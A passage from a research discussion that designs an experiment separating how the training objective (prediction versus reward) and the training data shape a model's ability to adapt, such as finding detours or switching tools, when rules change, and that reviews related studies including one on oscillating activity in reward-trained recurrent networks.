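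A copy trained to predict people's actions can learn to adapt from people who adapt, so the experiment should use two sets of recordings. In the first, the drivers take the best detour at every closure. In the second, most drivers follow their usual route to the barrier, and a few happen to take a detour. If both the prediction-trained and reward-trained copies find new detours after training on the first set, the drivers' goals may explain it. If only the reward-trained copy finds them with the second set, the training objective is the likely cause. The two copies should also be equally good at reaching the destination when the road is open, since a more skilled copy might find a detour more easily without being more goal-directed.

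Existing studies only partly isolate how the training objective affects a model's response to changed rules. Rawat's simulated shop used the same recordings for several objectives but did not change the rules afterward. The changed-rule tests on language models started from the same model but trained it on different answers. In the game with the key and the hammer, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues started reward training from copies of their predictors. The predictors' rate of changing tools was usually within two percentage points of the recorded players' rate. After reward training, the models changed tools less often where it didn't help and more often where it did, which closed 74 to 95 percent of the gap to the best possible play. But these models had also practiced on their own games, so the experiment changed both the objective and the data.

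*Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) comes closest to the part of the experiment that examines networks' internal activity. It compares small recurrent networks of the same kind trained on a decision task, either on reward or with a supervised loss. In the reward-trained networks, internal activity often kept oscillating instead of settling, particularly when the signal was ambiguous. Starting with a wider range of random connection strengths made oscillation much more common under reward training but had almost no effect under supervised training. The training objective can therefore change how a network reaches a decision. But oscillation is not a goal, and this study did not test what the networks would do if their choices began to have different effects.
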